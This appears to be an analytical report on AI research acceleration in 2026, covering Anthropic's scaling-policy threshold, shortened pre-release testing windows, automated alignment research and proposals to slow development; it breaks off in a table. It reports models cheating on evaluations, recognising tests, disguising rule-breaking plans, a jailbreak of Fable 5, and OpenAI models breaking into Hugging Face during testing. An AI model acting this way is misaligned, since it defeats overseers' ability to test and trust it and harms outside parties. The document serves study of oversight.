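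A reader of the public report could not tell whether "less than a factor of 2" meant something closer to 1.97 or to 1.2. At 1.97 times the old pace, a year's progress takes about 6.1 months, roughly three days more than the six months that a doubling requires. That difference is far too small to detect, and the uncertainty around METR's later estimate of 1.9x is many times larger.

The choice of baseline is also open to dispute. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended period without much AI help. If Anthropic's models improved faster in some earlier period, the ratio of recent pace to baseline pace would be lower.

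METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If so, a doubled pace would be only about 1.7 times what Anthropic could expect without AI, which on a strict reading falls short of the required doubling. But if AI had to supply the whole doubling, Anthropic would have little reason to also ask whether AI plausibly supplied a substantial part. Anthropic may instead be measuring the doubling against the rate it would have predicted from the earlier trend.

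Cotra thought, based on METR's public findings and the text of the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She was assessing the situation in October, while the researchers who leaned toward thinking it had not were assessing July, so the two views are compatible.

Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and about 1.7x in its card for Haiku 5.5 that autumn. These estimates don't show that progress slowed after July, when METR's figure was 1.97x. "At least 1.5x" doesn't exclude a doubling, and the Haiku card left out recent unreleased models that METR counted in its 1.9x. That choice of models changed the result by about 0.2, much more than the gap of 0.03 between 1.97x and a doubling.

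### Three versions of the prospectus

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had to file a prospectus, which warns investors about risks to the business. Zinner compared three versions of the passage on accelerating research.

In the first, filed on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that it had already failed to recognize one in time, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It kept its admission of the earlier failure but deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

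The admission helps explain why Anthropic relied on expectations. If it had waited for its models' scores to show a doubling, it could have missed the moment again. METR published its findings between the second and third versions, but the timing doesn't show that the findings changed Anthropic's view. The company had already warned that it might soon meet the threshold, and it knew the internal data better than METR did.

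Anthropic didn't name the future models it had in mind or give a figure or date for the acceleration it expected. It wrote that it was still assessing the data and the implications of having met the threshold. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. According to Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, the analysis he had promised on November 5 would also cover Anthropic's standing under the RSP and new safety and security measures.

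### A model below the threshold

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is dated November 9, the day before the November 10 filing. In it, Anthropic wrote that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain," and that the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's research staff.

Both statements can be true because a rate of progress is measured across a series of models. Suppose a company's baseline is 15 points a year, and its released models gained 28 points over the past year. That is 1.87 times the baseline, so the rate has not yet doubled, even with the newest model included. If tests on models still in training suggest another 17 points in the next six months, the company expects a rate of 34 points a year, or 2.27 times the baseline.

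The difference could determine whether Anthropic needs an outside review. The RSP requires one only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If the company has met the threshold only through models it expects to build, it could argue that no existing model triggers the review. Its commitment to delay when it is clearly ahead also applies to highly capable models that it will "imminently develop."

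### Late scores and private forecasts

An answer based on observation can come months late. On November 5, METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, which was 16 weeks earlier. At twice the old pace, researchers would make about 32 weeks' worth of progress in that time. Anthropic finished training Model 3 and Model 4 during those 16 weeks.

Acceleration also means that more progress happens between scheduled risk reports. At double the old pace, the three to six months between reports bring as much progress as six to 12 months used to. An earlier version of the RSP tied comprehensive testing partly to a fourfold increase in effective compute, so tests would have come sooner as progress sped up. That increase takes about 7.6 months with Anthropic's example of ninefold yearly growth, and 3.8 months with 81-fold growth. The present policy similarly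 requires extra analysis within 30 days if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed in public.

Letting Anthropic decide based on expectations removes some of the delay but makes the decision harder to check. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts for future models but could not publish them because of the redactions. The policy still requires a forecast after a doubling has shown up in the scores, because Anthropic must judge whether the trend is likely to bring further acceleration. A prediction that the speed-up will fade could keep the company below its threshold as easily as the opposite prediction put it above.

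Company officials make most of these judgments. Under the RSP, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer interprets the policy and decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is adequate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies McCandlish as that officer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review of a risk report, but it had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, which could let outsiders examine future forecasts before the results are known.

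If Anthropic published a forecast with numbers and dates, the public could also check it afterward. Without them, nobody could tell, even from the scores of the next few models, whether the company was right to say in November that it had met the threshold.

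## Time for testing models before release

Outsiders can examine a company's new model before release only if the company gives them access early enough. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle in which evaluators test a model, the developer fixes the faults they find, and the evaluators test it again before the developer decides whether to release it. The time allowed for testing therefore has to include repairs and a second round of tests. If evaluators find a serious fault on the last day, the developer must either postpone the release or release the model with the fault.

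### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

The first well-documented report that testing time was shrinking is the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 11, 2025). According to ZDNET's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), eight OpenAI staff and outside testers told the newspaper that they now had just days for evaluations that used to get several months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model due the week after the Financial Times article appeared.

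Testers found GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months. At that speed, testers given one week would have missed them, although by 2025 testers knew from earlier models what to look for.

The newspaper's sources also complained about which models OpenAI tested. The company had committed to testing for misuse, for example by training a model further on biological data to see how much it could help someone make a weapon. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Some evaluations also used checkpoints, which are versions saved before training ends, instead of the released model.

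Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. Swan, in *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race*, also quotes the company as saying that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the finished models. Outsiders who didn't have both versions before release couldn't check this claim.

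The Financial Times report is good evidence that some testers had very little time with o3, but METR had more time than they did. OpenAI wrote in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that METR's work spanned 15 days. METR wrote of "only three weeks" and warned that a more thorough evaluation would probably reveal more. According to a correction in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR didn't mean that it had less time with o3 than with o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model.

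### Disclosed access times

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the access times that developers and evaluators had published up to April 2026. The blogger compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked it, and advises readers to consult the original documents. The last column of the table separates figures that come only from this list from those with another source.

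| Model and release date | Outside evaluator | Disclosed time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Invited experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before release; length of access not given | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Invited experts | About 2.5 months before release, inferred from dates | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week | miclchen |
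| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | OpenAI; Swan |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access began 7 days before release | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
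| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not given | METR (2026) |

The table's first two rows measure something different from the rest, so the apparent drop from months to days isn't a like-for-like comparison. The GPT-4 figure starts when OpenAI began recruiting testers, and GPT-4o's testers saw several versions while the model was still in training. Most of the later figures describe one organization's work on a nearly finished model.

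Tracking one evaluator's time with one developer's models gives a fairer comparison. METR had about a week with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4.5, two or three weeks with o3, three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had about a week with each of two Anthropic models in late 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Both series are too short to establish a trend.

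Developers usually don't disclose how long outside evaluators had to test a model before release. miclchen found many models that outsiders had tested for an undisclosed period. These periods could be longer or shorter than the published ones, since a company has more reason to advertise a long period, but an evaluator is more likely to mention one that was too short, as METR did with o3. Contracts can also limit what evaluators publish. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information, though METR says the company's review changed none of its conclusions.

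Two standards from 2025 suggest how long a testing window should be. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks, and AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says novel systems often need that long. Of the later rows, only GPT-5's comes close to this length. METR got access on July 10, exactly 20 business days before the release on August 7, but it isn't clear that the access lasted until then. Twenty business days are 28 calendar days, and in the first half of 2026 Anthropic released a main model about every 29 days. A team that gave each of those models the recommended time would have had to start testing each one as soon as it finished the one before.

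A two-week window can also allow much less than two weeks of useful testing. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7, which turned out to be final. On November 12 it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. Most of its published results date from after the warning.

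Evaluators sometimes decide they have too little time to assess a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, first received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before the release. According to miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it would have needed significant time to develop the necessary experiments.

In July 2026 some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Axios doesn't identify the testers or the models they tested, so their testing windows can't be added to the table. Their accounts and the Financial Times report show that windows have become shorter in particular cases, but without a complete record of windows over time, nobody can tell whether the typical window has shrunk, or by how much. The cause is also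 uncertain, though the Financial Times' sources blamed competition.

Researchers also told Axios that they often had to share a single access point to the model, with a cap on usage. Suppose an evaluator wants 1,000 test runs of two hours each and the access point can handle 20 at once. The work takes 100 hours, or just over four days. If three other teams share the access point equally, it takes 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. The evaluator would complete only 420 of the 1,000 runs in a one-week window, so a company can cut testing by more than half by limiting access, even if it keeps the window the same length.

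### Which tests can go faster

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists the institute's testing methods, from question sets graded by software to studies with human volunteers. Computers can run thousands of questions at once, so a large question set takes hours with enough access to the model. Other tests depend on people or on steps done in sequence, so extra computing power does little to shorten them.

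Automated testing can take much less calendar time when it runs on many chips at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of chip time spent on an automated search for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that work on many kinds of request. That would take a single chip 80 years, but 10,000 chips could do it in about three days.

OpenAI has also automated part of predicting how a model will behave in use. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each, and used software to label the answers that broke OpenAI's rules. The predicted rate of violations was about the same as GPT-5.5's. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rare violations. The method suits ordinary conversations, but it can't cover uses that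 people invent only after they get the new model.

Studies of uplift, which measure how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, are much harder to speed up. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Organizers can recruit volunteers in advance, but the volunteers can't begin until they have the model. Checking a protocol in a laboratory then adds the full length of the experiment. The institute also uses randomized trials to study emotional dependence on AI, and if dependence takes a month to develop, a ten-day trial won't detect it.

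Evaluators can measure how long people need for a task, or how well they do it, months before the pre-release testing period and reuse these human baselines for every model. This works until the tasks become too easy for the models, as has begun to happen with METR's time horizon suite.

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave, takes longer as safeguards improve. The UK AI Security Institute reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. If the first took an hour, the second would take 40 hours, or a full working week. One expert with three working days would run out of time before finding the second model's weakness. Several experts could divide the search, but when a short test finds nothing, the result may still reflect the time limit more than the strength of the safeguards. The institute has found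 vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious software flaws that nobody had published. EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments for information about these flaws. Information about one flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million.

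More time doesn't help much if the model recognizes that it is in a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to tell when someone is evaluating them. After another week of such testing, evaluators would still have to guess what the model does when it thinks nobody is watching. When METR discarded the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, it had no data left on several of its most informative long tasks. METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but it based this partly on scores OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend.

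Even honest test results may not carry over to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about other settings from a test in one setting. Longer testing periods would let evaluators try more settings, but they could never try all the ones that users will create.

### Models that companies held back

Some companies have also delayed releases, which makes a steady decline in testing time less likely. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organizations. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes as the version with safeguards, and kept Mythos restricted. Anthropic chose not to sell the stronger model widely for at least two months, although it could have.

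Those months of restricted use didn't uncover every problem. On June 12, three days after the release, the US government barred people who weren't US citizens from using either model. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said other public models gave just as much help. It restored access on July 1, after working with the government on a system to detect such attempts. Amazon's discovery, within days of the release, shows the value of a fresh group of testers.

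The government intervened earlier with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. At its request, OpenAI began on June 26 by previewing the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for AI Safety reports that the preview was meant to allow safety evaluations before the public release. OpenAI kept testing during the preview but said it didn't want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default.

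Staged release gives evaluators time to test a model after the first partners receive it. For dangers that grow with the number of users, such as criminals using the model to break into computers, this works almost as well as a longer testing period before release. It is less useful if one of those partners could do serious damage with the model, or if someone steals it from them.

No US law guarantees evaluators a minimum testing period. In late September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary, so each company still decides when its evaluators get a model and for how long.

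### Harm before release

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that testing just before release comes too late. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quotes. A test before release protects the public from what users might do with a model. But a capable model with harmful goals of its own could cause harm before it has any users, because developers already give it access to computers and the freedom to act during training and internal evaluations.

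That July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while undergoing safety tests. The attack supports his argument. A longer window before release could not have prevented it, because the harm happened during testing.

METR had taken a similar view the previous November. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max considered two dangers that can arise before release: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire resources and evade shutdown. METR allowed that OpenAI might have been using equally capable models internally for 60 days. In that case, a two-week testing window before release would open on day 46 of internal use. The wait can be longer at Anthropic, whose Model 2 finished training in July 2026 and was still unreleased in November. A test timed to its release would have been at least three months late.

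METR therefore tried to assess models that OpenAI hadn't built yet. It extended the trend in time horizons six months ahead and estimated a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, which it considered too low for either danger. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The comparison shows how quickly a forecast can lose its safety margin when progress speeds up, though it doesn't refute METR's forecast, which covered only OpenAI's models and used an older set of tasks. METR had also warned that a break in the trend would invalidate its estimate.

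Testing during training would give evaluators more time and let them see a problem develop. OpenAI's system card for o3 also acknowledges that outsiders can offer only limited assurance by testing a fully trained model. But evaluators would need access to more than the model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying companies' internal incidents, whether training hides signs of worse behavior, and whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone noticing. These studies require internal records, which companies guard more closely than access to a model.

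Hobbhahn's argument applies best to harm that models cause on their own initiative. Misuse by outsiders still depends mainly on release, because they can't get help with a cyberattack from an unreleased model unless someone steals it. Early tests also can't replace later ones, since further training can add abilities or weaken safeguards. Evaluators, whose staff already struggle to test each model once, would have to test the same model several times.

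Testing earlier also means giving less finished models the tools and freedom that a realistic test requires. Chan thinks earlier tests, closer monitoring and more secure test environments would all help, but he doubts any of them solves the basic problem. He told Axios that people would still struggle to contain a system far more intelligent than they are.

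## Whether safety research keeps pace

Evaluators can test a model only with methods that safety researchers have already developed. When models improve faster, researchers have less time to develop those methods before the models that require them arrive. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat.

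The argument that safety research will fall behind as AI research speeds up depends on the unstated premise that safety research speeds up less than capability research. If AI tools sped up both equally, the time needed for a year's worth of either would shrink by the same proportion, and safety would not fall behind.

### When a safeguard is ready in time

Suppose a team needs *S* months at the old pace to develop a safeguard against a dangerous capability, and *w* of those months can't be hurried. At the old pace, the capability would arrive in *G* months. If capability research now goes *a* times as fast, and the part of the safety work that can be hurried goes *s* times as fast, the safeguard is ready in time if:

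w + (S − w)/s < G/a

Suppose the team needs 12 months (*S*) and has 18 (*G*), so at the old pace it finishes six months early. If both speeds double, it has nine months. It needs only six if all its work can be sped up. But if eight of the 12 months can't be shortened, it needs 8 + 4/2 = 10 months, so the project as a whole is only 1.2 times as fast and finishes a month late.

The table shows how fast the rest of the safety work would have to go at METR's estimate for Anthropic (2x) and at the ends of its range (1.3x and 3x).

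| Capability speed | Months available | Speed needed if w = 0 | Speed needed if w = 4 | Speed needed if w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 13.8 | No speed-up | No speed-up | No speed-up |
| 2x | 9 | Over 1.3x | Over 1.6x | Over 4x |
| 3x | 6 | Over 2x | Over 4x | Impossible |

In the last case, no tool can help, because eight months of unhurried work don't fit into six.

The result also depends on how much time safety research had to spare before the speedup. If it was on track to finish six months early, it can speed up less than capability research and still finish on time, but with no margin it has to speed up at least as much. A faster pace can even allow a project that was going to be late to finish on time. Suppose a safeguard takes 24 months at the old pace and so misses an 18-month deadline by six months. If capability research then doubles its speed, the deadline is nine months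 away, but if all the safety work triples its speed, the safeguard takes only eight months.

The model is only illustrative, because nobody knows these numbers for a real danger and the formula assumes one known danger, one project that starts today and constant speeds. It also treats the two kinds of research differently. METR's twofold estimate is for capability progress as a whole, including any time spent waiting for training runs, so the fair comparison in the late case is 2x for capabilities against 1.2x for safety.

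### Work that takes its own time

Nate Soares of MIRI distinguishes parallel research, which more people can finish sooner, from serial research, whose steps have to follow one another. In *a note about differential technological development*, he imagines that it takes 1,000 person-years of work to ensure the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work). Of that work, 900 person-years divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them.

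If AGI is 26 years away in this example, an acceleration of 8% (26/24) brings it forward by two years and leaves too little time for the serial work, even if all the parallel work gets done. Soares uses the example to argue against researchers who defend capability work by saying that it advances safety more than capabilities.

His figures are invented, and his argument depends on whether safety research really contains such long serial pieces of work. Such pieces are most plausible early in a field, before anyone has found the right concepts. Once a framework exists, many engineers can implement and improve it at the same time. Before that, ten newcomers may pursue ten separate ideas without finishing any of them sooner. The newcomers improve the odds that one idea works, but if that idea takes ten years to develop, the field still waits ten years.

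Slow feedback also limits how much AI can speed up practical safety work. A researcher can check whether a model has become better at programming by running its code, but may have to let the model work unsupervised for a week to learn how it behaves over that time. Testing seven successive fixes would then take seven weeks, even if AI wrote each one in a minute.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. When testers see a model misbehave less often, it may have become safer, or it may have become better at hiding what it does.

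People also have to review what AI produces, and AI produces more of it every month. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. The company screens each of their actions beforehand, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000. Reviewing each blocked decision for five minutes would take almost 1,800 hours, a month's work for about 11 full-time employees. Automatic screening saves a great deal of human labor, but the number of blocked decisions still grows with the number of agents.

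Institutions also have delays. If the pace of progress doubles, a rule that takes two years to go from proposal to enforcement will take effect after four years' worth of progress at the old pace. AI can help draft the text, but it can't shorten a consultation period that the law requires. Chan and colleagues point out that understanding a new technology and responding to it already takes years, and that time pressure could lead governments to pass restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. They also acknowledge that rapid progress could push governments to act sooner.

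### What safety researchers gain from stronger models

Some of the time that seems fixed is spent waiting for the right model to study. Researchers can't learn much about how a model behaves over days of independent work until one can work that long on its own. Faster capability research shortens this wait.

Suppose four of the eight fixed months in the late case are a wait of this kind. At double speed, the wait takes two months, the other fixed work takes four and the rest takes two. The total is eight months, so the team finishes within the nine available. The argument about lost time therefore depends on why the work is slow as well as how slow it is.

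A month of safety research may also be worth more once relevant models exist. A reply to *a note about differential technological development* argues that the key period runs from when people understand the basic shape of the systems that will lead to AGI until those systems become strongly superintelligent. It offers a rough guess that each doubling of this period could be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. If today's models already show that basic shape, the present acceleration is shortening the period in which safety researchers could learn the most, and so does more harm to safety work than an equally large acceleration would have done ten years ago.

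Better ways of dividing up work could allow more of it to be done in parallel. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw effort available or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide, coordinate and combine it. A laboratory with 10,000 agents and the means to coordinate only 1,000 of them gets little from the other 9,000. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project, are one example of this technology. Improvements in it would help capability researchers as well as safety researchers.

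### Automated alignment researchers

AI can also do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested it on alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make models behave as people intend. Two of the three worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship program.

The researchers chose ten known faults, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results.

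Each benchmark's score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would count as √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%. A method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved, which made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single test. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

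The agents found methods that significantly reduced all ten faults. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of these, no human idea improved every benchmark without damaging the model's other abilities.

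Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it. If 150 equally good methods differ only by random error, the top score will typically be more than 2.5 standard deviations too high, or about eight points if the standard deviation is three points.

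The agents were cheap, though. Five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips used to train the models. One human researcher cost up to $1,200 for a single idea. Even if people would do better with the same number of attempts, few safety teams could afford to pay for that many.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference in 30 paired runs. Both groups of agents had read the published literature, so this result doesn't show that they could do without human research. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one known approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review in a single run, the agents closed 21% of the gap, down from 29%.

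A further experiment came closer to the most important case, in which an existing model helps make its successor safe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on an automated behavior audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose among its attempts, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

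### Safety work that has no score

Chen and colleagues chose faults that benchmarks already measured, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is harder to supervise. People had to recognize each fault as a danger and design tests for it before the agents could begin. Models have done poorly at that earlier stage. They designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

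Short experiments were another advantage. If each round takes half an hour of training, five agents can test 150 methods in 30 rounds, or 15 hours. If a fault appeared only after the model had worked for three days, 30 rounds would take 90 days. Chen and colleagues are therefore concerned that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

How much safety research speeds up overall therefore depends on how much of it resembles these easily graded tasks. Suppose AI makes such tasks ten times as fast and all other safety work 1.2 times as fast. If the easily graded tasks took up half the time before the speedup, safety research would become 2.1 times as fast, about the same as METR's estimate for capabilities. If they took up a quarter, it would become only 1.5 times as fast.

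Even tasks with scores need supervision. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and some disguised plans that broke the rules. None of the study's reported results came from cheating, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Mistakes are much harder to catch when a task has no score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research includes important "fuzzy" tasks, many of which people can't supervise well. One such task would be judging whether 20 experiments together make a good case for releasing a model. A hundred agents might agree that they do, but if the agents all run on the same model, they may all miss the same problems.

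Bowkis and colleagues worry about safety research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor AI notice. Developers would then go ahead with the next model, wrongly believing it was safe. The formula can't represent this danger because it counts safety work as ready when the team finishes, whether or not the work is right. Bowkis and colleagues set aside cases where AI sabotages the research or where researchers know they have found no solution.

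### Safety's share of the effort

Safety research could also fall behind because developers put less effort into it. Papers are a poor way to compare effort for the same reasons they are a poor measure of progress, and headcounts are less informative when one employee can direct many agents. Measuring compute accounts for the agents' work, and Anthropic has published a compute figure.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures to help the public follow AI development, including how labs divide their compute. In a sample week, about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research went to safety, which included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The rest included capability research. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026)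 dates the sample week to July 13–20.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. Soni adds that when work advanced safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which lowers the safety figure. A single week is also a small sample, and a large training run that week would have lowered safety's share.

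Safety received 12% of the compute used in research carried out by AI. If such research used a quarter of all research compute, safety's overall share of 6% means it received 4% of the rest. The higher share could mean that Anthropic gives safety priority when it assigns work to agents, or that the agents' capability experiments are smaller than the ones people run. These percentages don't measure speed. If total research compute triples and safety's share stays at 6%, safety researchers have three times as much compute.

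Companies can be compared only if they draw the line between safety and capabilities work in the same place. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log the chip time behind all its work and classify it by shared rules. Classification is difficult because the same experiment can serve both purposes. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can prevent harm and also makes the model more useful to customers.

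According to an unconfirmed report, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment don't confirm this. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up its competitors, but the percentage of its compute used for safety would help them little, and Anthropic had already published such a figure.

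### Fourteen proposed measures

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and of the consequences. Several concern what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

| Measure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Whether models improve as quickly on safety tasks as on capability tasks |
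| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Where people still improve the result |
| Tests with deliberate sabotage | How much of it the company's oversight catches |
| Misalignment tests | How often models deceive, cheat or sabotage work |
| Compute efficiency | How quickly the compute needed for a fixed capability falls |
| Staff surveys | How much AI helps safety teams and other teams |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Its influence on research priorities, training runs and releases |
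| Researchers' use of time | How many hours people spend on oversight |
| Later checks of AI's work | How many defects got past each level of review |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI tries to undermine real research, and how seriously |
| Number and performance of researchers | How many people remain to do the work and oversee it |
| Distribution of compute | Which research activities receive it |
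| Compute's share of research spending | Whether companies are replacing labor with machines |
| Permissions | What AI may do without human approval |

Some of these figures are much easier to collect than others. A company could list its AI systems' permissions or survey its staff fairly quickly, but checking old work for defects would require a record of which work AI produced and who reviewed it. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could then publish industry totals.

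The measures are more informative together. If AI takes a larger part in important decisions while its work contains more defects, the company needs more oversight. If the number of researchers also falls, fewer people are available to provide that oversight.

Researchers could use three of the measures to directly compare the speed of safety and capability research: performance on research tasks, trials with people, and staff surveys. Existing task tests mostly cover software engineering, so they would first have to develop more tasks that resemble safety research. Trials would give better evidence of how AI affects people's work, but they cost more and face the difficulties METR had with its productivity studies.

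Surveys are the quickest option, and exaggerated answers are less of a problem when comparing teams. Suppose capability researchers report that AI makes them three times as fast, and safety researchers report that it makes them twice as fast. If both groups exaggerate by the same factor, the ratio between their answers is still right. The ratio would be wrong if safety researchers were more cautious about claiming gains, or if the two groups understood the question differently.

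Anthropic already has such data in the team surveys it showed METR. If it published the results for its safety teams beside those for the teams that train models, readers would have a first estimate of whether safety research there is keeping pace.

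## Pauses, waiting periods and proposals to slow development

Developers can also give safety work more time by slowing their own work. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training models, using them internally and releasing them. A delay in one of these doesn't necessarily slow the others. A company that holds back a release can still use the model to build the next one, and one that postpones a training run can keep improving its methods.

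| Measure | What it slows | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Training that prepares its latest models for use | Two weeks, but longer for its largest planned run | OpenAI's decision |
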